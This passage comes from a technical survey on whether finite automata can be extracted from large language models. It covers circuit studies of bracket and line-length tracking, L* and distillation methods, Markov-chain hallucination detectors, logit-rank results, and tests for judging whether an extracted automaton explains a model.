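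This substitute fails in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets among ten tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the model closes it as though it were flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with `]]` by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it.

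Dense models of similar ability made the same error on long lists, so they may use the same method. The method resembles Huang and colleagues' averaging program for nested brackets, but that program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and adding other tokens would not change which is more common. The two methods seem to share only the averaging.

These circuits cover very little of what the models do. Every task had only two possible answers, and the researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, choosing ones that looked simple. Even the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the published description leaves out another 59 components. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, so nobody can yet train one that matches a current large model.

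### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. Many emails, court rulings and source files have lines of a fixed maximum width, and the model learned to predict where they break. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, so "tin" would still fit but "aluminum" would not. The model has to work this out from tokens that carry no information about their length.

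For line widths up to 150 characters, an automaton would need 11,325 states, one for each combination of a width and a character count within that width. Haiku represents the count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions of the residual stream. Ten features mark overlapping stretches of the curve, such as 35 to 55 characters. This representation is continuous and approximate, although the count is a whole number. Probes could typically recover the count to within about five characters.

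The model estimates the number of characters since the last line break instead of adding them up one token at a time. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate how many tokens ago the break was, multiply by an average of about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. The token for each line break stores the width of the line before it.

Other heads then compare the count with that width. Each is tuned to a different distance from the end of the line, and together they estimate how many characters remain. Late in the model, this estimate and the length of the likely next word lie along separate directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91% of comparisons on real data, such a boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't.

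Removing the six dimensions greatly affected prediction only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with a different one changed whether the model broke the line. Some of the counting heads also attend to the symbols `@@`, which mark positions in files that list changes to code. Inserting these symbols into the example disrupted a correct prediction that the model had given a 79% probability. These tests provide stronger evidence for the main steps than there is for any other structure found in text-trained models.

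Gurnee and colleagues still cover only part of one decision. They did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, what it does when the width changes, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

Parts of the mechanism are useful for other tasks, however. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that compare a position with a target length using the same geometry. The heads respond more strongly as the model approaches the end of, say, a ten-word sentence it was asked to write. They also work when the model must infer the length. In one test, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, and the researchers replaced the activity at the end of each with activity from shorter strings. The model then usually ended a third string at about the shorter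 length. The same heads were active in tables made of text characters and near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar curve for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain it made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions did not. This smaller model does the task poorly, missing the target by 13.5 characters on average. Training it only to bring the curve closer to an ideal spiral reduced the error to 7.3, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 4.6. But copying the improved curve into the original model, without the other changes from training, reduced the error only to 12.9. The curve is necessary for the task, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the model.

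## Can an automaton be extracted from a large language model?

Researchers found the quotation-mark circuit and Haiku's character count by studying one behaviour at a time. Extracting an automaton from a whole language model would need a more systematic method. L\*, which recovers small automata from small networks, is the obvious candidate because it needs only the network's outputs.

### The cost of L\* with a real vocabulary

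L\* must determine where every symbol leads from every state. The machine that counts a's modulo 3 has three states and two symbols, so there are six transitions to check. A machine with 1,000 states and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100 million transitions.

Each transition takes about one query per suffix in the observation table. If the answers are only yes or no, distinguishing 1,000 states takes at least ten suffixes, because nine allow only 512 different rows. With about 100,000 transitions per state, that is about a billion queries, or 12 days at 1,000 queries per second, which is feasible for a large company. But a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states predicted news text much worse than a small LSTM, so 1,000 states would probably be far too few. A million states would take about 2 trillion queries, or more than 60 years at the same speed.

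A query to a language model returns probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just a yes or no. This reduces the number of suffixes needed, but not the number of transitions. For example, the distribution after "The cat" includes the probability of "sat", but not the model's predictions after "The cat sat".

Mascherbauer and Aichernig mention extensions of L\* to machines with richer outputs, including Markov decision processes. Probabilities cause a further problem because two prefixes almost never give exactly the same distribution. The learner therefore has to ignore small differences, and the number of states depends on how large a difference it ignores.

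Existing extractions of probabilistic automata involve alphabets much smaller than a large language model's vocabulary. In *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, Baumgartner and Verwer (2024) learned deterministic probabilistic automata from ten competition networks with alphabets of 7 to 66 symbols. In these automata, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. The algorithm keeps a tree of the strings it has queried and grows it by appending every symbol to each string at the edge. The second round adds 4,356 strings for an alphabet of 66 symbols and would add 10 billion for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

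The extracted automata had 10 to 91 states. Nine of the ten runs took between 3 and 29 minutes on a laptop. The tenth took 106 minutes and was the only one to reach the limit of six rounds. The errors were tiny, but Baumgartner and Verwer measured them on the probabilities of whole strings and accepted any error up to 0.0001. Comparing next-token probabilities would be a stricter test. With 20 equally likely symbols, for example, every string of four symbols has a probability below 0.00001, so an automaton could give all of them a probability of zero and still pass.

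### Restricting what the model can write

One way to shrink the alphabet is to restrict the symbols the model can output. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (2024). They used a second automaton, called a guide, to specify which symbols are allowed at each point. They then set the probabilities of all other symbols to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1.

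The Omit-Zero learning algorithm puts two prefixes in the same state if they allow the same continuations and the model's distributions roughly agree after each one. To test for rough agreement, it can divide the range from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals and check that each probability falls in the same interval for both prefixes. This gives well-defined groups, although it treats 0.0201 and 0.0299 as the same but 0.0199 and 0.0201 as different. The algorithm also avoids queries about forbidden strings. On random automata with about 1,000 states, in which most symbols were forbidden, it was about 24 times as fast as the standard method. For equivalence queries, it follows random paths through its current automaton and compares the automaton's predictions with GPT-2's.

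In the first experiment, the guide allowed sentences that began "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and ended with one of ten subjects. Carrasco and colleagues kept only the two most likely symbols at each step. The learned automaton contained these probabilities:

| Opening | Words encoded with a space in front | Words encoded without a space |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
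| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The difference between the columns comes from the tokenizer. GPT-2 encodes "medicine" as one token if there is a space in front and otherwise as three ("med", "ic" and "ine"), in which case the word's probability is the product of the three tokens' probabilities. GPT-2's apparent associations thus depend on a technical setting unrelated to men, women or medicine.

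The automaton's numbers are also rescaled to sum to 1, so they aren't GPT-2's own probabilities. If GPT-2 gave medicine 4% and engineering 3%, the automaton would show 0.57 and 0.43. The higher figure for women therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 is more likely to continue their sentence with "medicine".

The second experiment tested how well an automaton fits GPT-2. Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 write numbers between 0 and 1 and compared 10,000 of them with 10,000 from a learned automaton. When the guide allowed only the ten digits and the learner had 30 seconds, statistical tests could not distinguish the two sets. The p-values were between 0.49 and 0.99, where a value near zero would indicate a difference.

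The learner had 300 seconds when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens. The automaton still matched when the researchers sorted the numbers into ten ranges, which mostly tests the first digit, but it clearly failed when they used 20 ranges or compared the numbers' lengths. The time limit was ten times as long but the alphabet was about a hundred times as large, so the learner probably explored far fewer of the possible states. If so, the fit began to fail with an alphabet about 1% the size of a modern vocabulary.

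An automaton learned this way describes GPT-2 and the guide together. In the experiment on professions, the guide fixed nearly the whole shape of the automaton, and GPT-2 supplied the numbers on its transitions. Such an automaton can be enough to check a model for a particular bias if the encoding is right, but it shows little about how many states GPT-2 would need if it were free to write anything.

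### Imitating a model with a hidden Markov model

Researchers can also sample text from a language model and fit a hidden Markov model to the samples. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Researchers choose the number of states in advance and don't need to query the language model separately for each transition.

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) used a method they named GeLaTo to distill a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states from GPT-2 Large. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on short sentences about everyday scenes, then trained the hidden Markov model for 40 rounds, each with 200,000 new samples of 32 tokens.

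Its successor, Ctrl-G, used a larger language model, the 7-billion-parameter TULU2-7B. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, sampled 5 million story continuations from it and trained a hidden Markov model with 32,768 states on them. The hidden Markov model has about 2 billion parameters, more than a quarter as many as the language model it imitates. Just over half are in the transition table, which has a probability for each of the 32,768² pairs of states.

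Both teams wanted to control a language model, not explain it. Suppose a sentence has to end with "in the park". Choosing each word well requires knowing how likely the model is to reach that ending after that word, which would mean adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations. In a hidden Markov model, later words depend on earlier ones only through the current state, so a short recursive calculation gives the corresponding probability.

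The method then multiplies the language model's probability for each possible next word by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the probability that the sentence will end correctly after that word. Suppose the language model gives "walking" a probability of 0.02 and "sleeping" 0.03, and the hidden Markov model estimates the probability of a correct ending as 0.10 after "walking" and 0.02 after "sleeping". The products are 0.002 and 0.0006, so "walking" becomes more than three times as likely as "sleeping".

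Ctrl-G met the required constraints in 100% of its tests, while GPT-4 met them in 57% when continuing a story and 36% when filling a gap. Ctrl-G gives a probability of zero to any word that would make the constraint impossible to meet, so it would reach 100% even if its hidden Markov model imitated TULU2 poorly.

The quality of the text is better evidence. In the GeLaTo experiments, the generated sentences came closer to human-written ones as the hidden Markov model gave higher probabilities to GPT-2's samples. The gap-filling task in Ctrl-G is a harder test because TULU2 was given only the text before the gap. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so only the hidden Markov model could guide the story towards it. Human raters gave the results an average of 3.67 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for GPT-4. The hidden Markov model must have captured something about how one passage leads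 to another, although the scores are also partly due to TULU2, which picked the most likely of 128 attempts.

The hidden Markov model is still not a substitute for the language model. Its state can store only a limited amount about the past, however good the training samples are. Both methods leave fluency mostly to the language model. Each set of samples covered only one kind of text, so a hidden Markov model for everything that TULU2 can write would presumably need many more states. Doubling the number of states quadruples the size of the transition table and the computation for each token.

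The tables may contain much less information than their size suggests. *Norm-Q* (Gao and Yang, 2025) uses the example of a hidden Markov model with 4,096 states and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, used for the same kind of control. More than 80% of the numbers in the model's two main tables were below 0.00001. Setting the smallest 85% to zero hardly changed the output. At 86%, the output became garbled because some states had lost all their transitions or tokens.

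Gao and Yang then rounded every probability to 8 bits and rescaled each row to sum to 1. The rounding set 99.96% of the entries in the token table to zero, leaving about 20 tokens per state on average, but the generated sentences were as good as before. Someone could read 20 tokens and guess what a state stands for. However, the experiment only tested whether the hidden Markov model could still steer GPT-2 towards a few keywords, and a model could do this well but describe GPT-2 poorly.

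### Turning activations into a Markov chain

All these automata come from a model's outputs. Other researchers build automata from a model's internal activity, much as Omlin and Giles did with recurrent networks. In *LUNA*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2023) record a language model's activity at each token of its answers. In Llama-7B, that is 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 numbers per token.

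A grid over so many dimensions would have far too many boxes, so the researchers first reduce the activity to the few directions in which it varies most. They then divide this smaller space into boxes or clusters. For example, three directions with ten intervals each give 1,000 boxes. Each box or cluster becomes a state, and the researchers count how often one state follows another. The result is a Markov chain, which is like a hidden Markov model except that the states are visible.

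The chain can serve as a detector once each state has a score. For truthfulness, the score is the average truthfulness of the answers that passed through the state, so a new answer is suspicious if it passes through low-scoring states. Such a detector is usually measured by its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

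LUNA reached an AUC of 0.83 at detecting inputs altered to mislead the model. This was a favourable result from a study that tried 180 combinations of settings, and the quality of the chains depended heavily on them.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Polling Hallucinations in Large Language Models via State Transition Dynamics*, used a similar method to detect false answers, with fewer than 100 labelled examples. They fitted one Markov chain to true answers and another to false ones, and classified a new answer by which chain made its sequence of clusters more likely. In another version, they fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences of clusters. Across four models with 13 billion parameters, the AUC on two sets of questions was:

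| Detector | What it uses | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheck | Consistency between a model's answers | 0.60–0.65 | 0.62–0.67 |
| Internal State | Activity at the last token | 0.64–0.67 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Markov chain | Clusters of activity at every token | 0.71–0.73 | 0.62–0.68 |
| Hidden Markov model | Clusters of activity at every token | 0.83–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |

Zhu and colleagues argue that hallucinations are probably driven by how a model's internal state changes from token to token. Their best detector gives little support to this idea. They use the order of the clusters to fit its hidden Markov model, but when they score an answer, they replace the probability of each hidden state given the previous one with that state's overall frequency in true or false answers. Shuffling the clusters in an answer would therefore not change its score. The plain Markov chain, which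 uses the order for scoring too, did much worse.

The detector may only be picking up certain kinds of activity that false answers produce more often than true ones. Using every token instead of only the last would help it detect this activity. The detector could still be a useful alarm, but that doesn't depend on the chain correctly describing the computation.

There are other reasons to doubt that these chains describe how the model works. In an automaton, the next state depends on the next symbol, but these transitions have no symbols. The chain can predict which cluster is likely to come next, but not how the word "not" would change the state. The next cluster in the chain also depends only on the current one, while a transformer can use every earlier position. The detection results are correlations, so only causal interventions could show that a cluster matters.

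Researchers can build an automaton's states from an AI agent's actions instead of its model's activations. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues, 2026) combines automata learning with abstractions from a language model to find agents' strategies. These strategies describe what an agent does, not how its model computes.

### Low-rank structure in the logits

Before trying to extract an automaton, one can test whether a model has a property that every small deterministic automaton must have. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) applies this test using a large table of predictions. Each row represents a history, which is text the model has already read. Each column pairs a future, which is a possible continuation, with a token that might come after it. The entry is the model's logit for that token after the history and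 the future. Each logit is the logarithm of the token's probability minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary, which puts all the logits on the same scale.

Each row contains the model's predictions after one history, for every possible continuation. Two histories with identical rows can therefore share a state in the automaton, as in the Myhill–Nerode theorem.

Suppose a weighted automaton has the two states of the parity machine. In Even, it emits 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. In Odd, it emits each with probability 0.5. The logit of 1 is then half the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 0.69, in Even and 0 in Odd. The logit of 0 is always minus the logit of 1, so the columns for 1 are enough:

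| History | State | No future | Future 0 | Future 1 | Future 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | Even | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 | Even | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | Odd | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 10 | Odd | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 11 | Even | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

Every row is a copy of one of the same two, no matter how many histories and futures we add, so the rank (the number of linearly independent rows) is 2. Similarly, a deterministic automaton with n states gives a table of rank at most n.

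A weighted automaton that isn't deterministic, such as a hidden Markov model, has a similar property, but for probabilities. With two states, the probability of history h followed by future f is

p(hf) = a₁(h) b₁(f) + a₂(h) b₂(f),

where aᵢ(h) is the total weight of the paths that spell h and end in state i, and bᵢ(f) is the total weight of the paths that spell f from there. Every row of a table of these probabilities is a mixture of the same two rows, b₁ and b₂, so its rank is at most 2. The logarithm of a sum doesn't split up in this way, so a hidden Markov model with few states can still have a high rank in its logits.

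### Measuring the rank

The full table for a language model is far too large to compute. Golowich and colleagues took up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from short fragments of text, such as passages of Wikipedia. OLMo, the open model in their main experiments, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Even this smaller table would have up to about 10 trillion entries, so they kept only the 50 most likely tokens for each future.

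Real tables never have an exactly low rank, so the question is how well a low-rank table can approximate them. One can write any table as a sum of simple tables of rank 1, ordered from largest to smallest. The singular value σᵢ measures the size of the i-th one. In these experiments, the singular values roughly followed a power law,

σᵢ ≈ C / i^α,

where a larger α means that they shrink faster. The exponent α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b, a trained model with 7 billion parameters, and slightly above ½ for most of the other trained models. It was 0.374 for an untrained version of the smaller OLMo-1b.

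The threshold is ½ because the error of an approximation depends on the squares of the singular values it omits. These squares shrink as 1/i^(2α), so their sum stays finite as the table grows only if 2α is greater than 1. When α is above ½, a fixed rank is enough for any chosen relative error, however large the table becomes, whereas below ½ the rank has to grow in proportion to the table. Training therefore seems to create a kind of structure that the architecture doesn't have on its own.

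A model's last layer limits the rank only of its predictions for a single next token, which can't account for this structure. The model computes a new vector after each combination of a history and a future, so the rank of the larger table could still be enormous.

In a second test, Golowich and colleagues used the approximation to generate text. They expressed one history as a weighted sum of other histories, ran OLMo-1b only on those others, and added up its logits with the same weights. The resulting 15-token continuations were closer to the model's normal predictions than those of a version that saw only the last five tokens. The low-rank structure can therefore be used to generate text, at least short text, and not only to summarize the table statistically.

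However, the exponent of 0.536 is only just above ½, and a fixed rank can still be very large. If the power law held exactly, the relative error would shrink with the rank r as r^(−0.036), so halving it would require about 230 million times the rank. Golowich and colleagues expect the same law to hold for much larger tables, but note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the tables grow, and a small further fall would put it below ½. The measurements also used histories of at most 200 characters, so they can't show how many dimensions a model needs to keep track of a long document.

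### Why low rank does not give a small automaton

Golowich and colleagues proved that low logit rank is equivalent to a simple kind of recurrent network. The network carries a vector x of d numbers. After reading token z, it updates the vector and predicts the next token by

x_new = A_z x,  next-token probabilities = softmax(B x_new),

where A_z is a matrix that belongs to the token z, and B turns the vector into logits. In the version that the theorem covers, the matrices may also depend on the position in the text. A language model over texts of a fixed length can be written in this form with d numbers exactly when its logit table has rank at most d, wherever one divides the text into history and future.

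This is close to a weighted automaton, which also multiplies a vector by one matrix per symbol. But a weighted automaton gets probabilities directly from the vector, without a softmax, and its matrices don't change with position. Merrill and colleagues used the same update to repair state-space models.

Every deterministic automaton with few states has a low logit rank, but the converse is false. Suppose a model reads bits and keeps one number, which starts at 0. At each step it halves the number, adds the latest bit, and uses the result as the logit for the next bit being 1. After 1, 11 and 111, the number is 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and each further 1 brings it closer to 2 without ever reaching it. Each of these histories gives a different prediction, so an exact automaton would need infinitely many states.

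The rank of the table is nevertheless only 2. If the number is x after a history, then the logit after one more bit is x/2 plus that bit, and the logit after two more bits is x/4 plus a term that depends only on those two bits. Every row is therefore x times one fixed row, plus another fixed row. The network needs a vector of only two numbers, x and a constant 1.

Rounding x to the nearest tenth would give a small automaton with a small error, because there is only one number to round. If a model needed 500 numbers, dividing the range of each into just two intervals would give 2^500 possible combinations. Low rank limits how many numbers a state contains, but it doesn't limit how many different states there are.

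A linear recurrent network might still be a better target for extraction than a discrete automaton. Learning one from text samples alone would be hard, because such networks can represent parity with noise, which researchers believe is computationally hard to learn. But Golowich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can learn the network efficiently if it can query the logits after any history. The number of queries grows polynomially with d, the vocabulary size, the length of the texts and the required accuracy. The proof assumes that the rank is exactly low. In real models the rank is only approximately low, and Golowich and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to them.

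The extracted network would also be large. If the vector had 500 numbers and each of 100,000 tokens had its own 500-by-500 matrix, the matrices would have 25 billion entries in total, more than three times the number of parameters in OLMo-7b. They would be no easier to understand than the original model until someone found a pattern in them.

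## What evidence would show that an extracted automaton explains a large model?

Even a small, readable automaton extracted from a large model might describe the model inaccurately. The simplest check is to compare their predictions token by token, but two systems that agree on most tokens can still disagree somewhere in most long sequences. If they agree on 99% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on every token of a 200-token sequence is only 0.99^200, or about 13%.

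The errors may also fall on the tokens where the state matters. Suppose a file of code closes a string every 50 tokens, and half the strings use single quotation marks and half use double. An automaton that predicted everything else correctly but guessed the type of closing mark would be wrong on one token in 100, so it would be 99% accurate without tracking the type.

### Two tests from the Myhill–Nerode condition

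Vafa and colleagues proved that a model that allows exactly the right next tokens after every valid prefix also allows exactly the right sequences. Their Connect-4 example showed that this guarantee doesn't hold when the next tokens are only nearly right, so they designed two tests that compare longer continuations.

The compression test takes two prefixes that lead to the same state of the true automaton. It samples continuations that the model allows after the first prefix and checks whether the model also allows them after the second. In most of the experiments, a model "allows" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The distinction test takes two prefixes that lead to different states and uses the shortest continuations that are valid after one but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model also allows after only one prefix.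 Precision is the share of the model's own distinctions that are correct.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections, and a state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths under varying traffic, or random walks:

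| Training routes | Most probable next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths, varying traffic | Almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | Almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model got a perfect compression score on one-turn continuations. Its score fell to 0.50 only on longer ones, so a next-token test could not have revealed the problem.

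The compression test is strict, because a pair of prefixes fails if even one of 30 sampled continuations does. But the low scores matched a practical weakness. When the researchers replaced 10% of the turns with other legal turns to simulate detours, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid routes when they replaced half the turns.

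Even the random-walk model's errors were more than occasional slips. The researchers reconstructed the street map implied by its routes and found streets with physically impossible directions. When they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

On the board game Othello, a model trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 for compression, while one trained on championship games scored 0.00. The two had scored about equally on earlier next-token and probe tests. Championship games probably teach a model which moves are good rather than which moves are legal.

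Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating, but its compression score was 0.21. When two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it often judged a new clue differently after one set than after the other. Random errors could also lower the score, since each pair of sets was tested with five new clues, but the error rate would have to be about 16% per judgement to bring it down to 0.21. The models in this test are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

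To test an extracted automaton this way, a researcher would replace the street map with it and check whether the language model groups prefixes as the automaton does.

### What the other tests rule out

An automaton can score well because the task is easy, so the score needs a baseline of equal size. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, show that a baseline can change the conclusion. They gave each Othello board a random label, fine-tuned a transformer on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to other games that led to the same board. A transformer pretrained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, but one without pretraining and with the same architecture scored 0.71, so pretraining had not helped.

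In the same experiments, models erred systematically, tending to group states that allow the same next tokens. On a row of five squares, for example, a walker can move left, move right or stay put from any of the middle three, so distinguishing those squares does little to help a model predict the next token. An automaton extracted from next-token predictions alone could merge them too.

Longer and rarer inputs exclude agreement that holds only on familiar ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such inputs by playing chess against 24 transformers. Their program played White and made only legal moves. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, the results depended heavily on how White chose its moves:

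| White plays | Games in which the model made an illegal move |
|---|---|
| The legal move that the model rates most probable | 17% |
| A random legal move | 67% |
| The legal move after which the model gives some illegal reply the highest probability | 97% |

None of the 24 models always played legally. This method also avoids the 1% threshold, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary, because it uses only the move the model actually makes. The equivalent for an extracted automaton would be to search for valid strings on which the automaton and the model differ, instead of sampling strings at random.

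Swapping internal states rules out an automaton whose states merely correlate with the model's activity. Balogh and Jelasity trained probes to read the board from their chess models. If a model used that board to choose its moves, then positions that the probe misread should have led to illegal moves. But when White aimed for such positions, the models trained on random games made illegal moves less often than when White moved at random. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that the board found by the probe played no causal role in most of the models.

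Researchers can test directly whether the supposed state plays a causal role by using activation patching to swap it between runs. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches what the automaton would produce from the new state.

If an explanation correctly predicts errors that nobody has yet observed, it can't have been fitted to them. The accounts of CodeLlama's boxes and of closing nested lists both passed this test. An automaton that follows the correct rules can't pass it, because it predicts no errors.

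Repeating the extraction with other seeds and models shows whether the result is an accident of one training run. If the results differ, the automaton could still be right about the first model, but we could conclude less from it about language models in general. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Its measure of whether two models use the same algorithm averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. Earlier work also found that the families use different circuits for this task.

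### A worked example: quotes and brackets in Python

Nobody seems to have run all these tests on one automaton extracted from a large model. Quotation marks and brackets in Python would be a good place to start, because a parser gives the correct state after every symbol, and researchers have already found small circuits for both in sparse models. OLMo-7b would be a suitable model because its weights and training data are both public, and a researcher could use the data to check how rare a test string is.

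The alphabet has seven symbols: `'`, `"`, `(`, `)`, `[`, `]` and `x`, which stands for any stretch of code or text without those marks. The test leaves out comments, backslashes and triple quotes because they have their own rules.

**States.** Python's rules for quotation marks need three states:

| Current state | `'` | `"` | Bracket | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a string | Single-quoted | Double-quoted | Outside, with a new list of open brackets | Outside |
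| Single-quoted | Outside | Single-quoted | Single-quoted | Single-quoted |
| Double-quoted | Double-quoted | Outside | Double-quoted | Double-quoted |

Inside a string, brackets are ordinary text and don't change the list of open brackets. With two bracket types and at most three open at once, there are 15 possible lists, so the full automaton has 3 × 15 = 45 states. It needs no garbage state if the test uses only valid code. A perfect Python programmer would follow this automaton, but the one extracted from OLMo may differ.

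To query the model on a string of symbols, the researcher turns the string into, say, 20 different snippets of code and runs the model on each. The model's answer for a snippet is whichever of five characters (the two quotation marks, the two closing brackets and the line break) has the highest total probability of coming next, summed over all the tokens that begin with it. The researcher then takes the majority answer over the 20 snippets. This method needs no threshold because it compares probabilities with each other.

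The extraction puts two prefixes in the same state if the answers match after every continuation that is valid for both. It needs continuations because the immediate answer is `'` in all 15 single-quoted states. Closing the string and then one bracket at a time reveals which brackets are open. For the Python machine, 21 continuations can separate all 45 states, each made of up to two closing brackets, with or without a single or double quotation mark in front. If OLMo follows Python's rules, the extraction takes at most about 120,000 model runs, or two minutes at 1,000 runs per second.

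**Rivals.** The researcher then compares the automaton with simpler explanations on new snippets, chosen so that the explanations disagree:

| Rival explanation | Code that separates it from the automaton |
|---|---|
| The model remembers only the last two marks (43 states) | `( [ a ] + b` and `[ [ a ] + b` end with the same two marks but need different closing brackets |
| An earlier quotation mark makes another one likely | In `( 'a' + b`, the string has already closed |
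| The model averages over all tokens to estimate depth | In a long nested list, the average falls although the depth stays the same |

The first rival has almost as many states as the automaton, so it also serves as the baseline of equal size. The second is a skip-trigram, which predicts the next token from the current token and one earlier token, however far back. Sun and Toneva point out that even a transformer with one attention layer can close brackets and quotations this way. The third is the method Gao and colleagues found in their sparse model.

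The new snippets should also include strings at least ten times as long as those used for extraction, and names that rarely occur in the training data.

**Interventions.** Take the snippets `f ( "red car` and `f ( 'red car`. In the sparse model, the opening mark stores the quote type, so the researcher would look there first. Using half of the snippet pairs, the researcher finds a few dimensions of the residual stream that seem to hold the type. On the other half, the researcher copies the values in those dimensions from the single-quoted snippet into the run on the double-quoted one, then gives the model more text. The automaton predicts these answers:

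| | Nothing added | `"` added | `"` and then `'` added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the swap | `"` | `)` | `'` |
| With the swap | `'` | `'` | `)` |

After the swap, the model should treat `"` as ordinary text, and `'` should close the string. The bracket should still be open, because the swap changed only the quote type. An intervention that only raised the score of `'` would give the right answer in the first two columns but fail in the third. The researcher would repeat the test for the bracket list.

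The experiment needs three controls. Copying from another double-quoted snippet should change nothing. Swapping the same number of random dimensions should work much less well. The search for dimensions should also fail on an untrained copy of OLMo. If it succeeds there, the search may be flexible enough to produce the effect by itself.

The researcher should decide before starting which results would count for or against the automaton. As a description of OLMo's behaviour, it fails if it predicts the new snippets no better than the 43-state rival, or if the number of states keeps growing as the snippets get longer. As an account of the mechanism, it fails if swaps produce all three predicted answers no more often than swaps of random dimensions do. If they produce all three in, say, 90% of cases, that would be strong evidence that the automaton describes the mechanism.

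Each difference between the extracted automaton and Python's predicts an error by OLMo, and the researcher can test that prediction by writing new code. If the two automata are identical, every error OLMo makes is evidence against the extracted automaton.

The quotation marks would probably pass, but the brackets might not. If OLMo relies on an average, as the smaller models seemed to, each extra stretch of x would lower that average slightly. The automaton would then need different states for different amounts of x, so it would keep growing. But OLMo is much larger than those models and may have learned a better method.

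### Objections

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that inspecting one part of a network can be misleading. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two types of brackets, nested up to four deep, from 40 random starting points. Every model was at least 97% accurate, but their attention patterns differed from each other almost as much as random patterns would. The average difference was 2.2 to 2.3, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. An intuitive solution would attend to the last unclosed bracket, but most of the models' attention patterns did not pick it out.

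They also proved that a transformer can generate these brackets while spreading its attention evenly over all earlier positions, so the attention pattern reveals nothing about the task. Inspecting any single weight matrix is no more reliable, because two transformers that behave differently can have that matrix in common.

These results are a good reason not to infer an automaton from a picture of an attention head, but they don't count against tests that change a state and follow the whole network's output. One useful query from Wen and colleagues is to insert a matched pair such as `[ ]`, which should leave later predictions unchanged. The models whose predictions changed less did better on strings about 16 times as long as those in training.

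Even an accurate automaton may not explain how a model works, because many mechanisms can implement the same automaton. Sun and Toneva built transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. All were at least 96% accurate. The correct lists form a regular language whose smallest automaton has 1,025 states, one for each possible set of numbers seen so far and one for lists that have already failed. That automaton describes what all 600 networks are meant to do, but it doesn't show which algorithm any of them uses.

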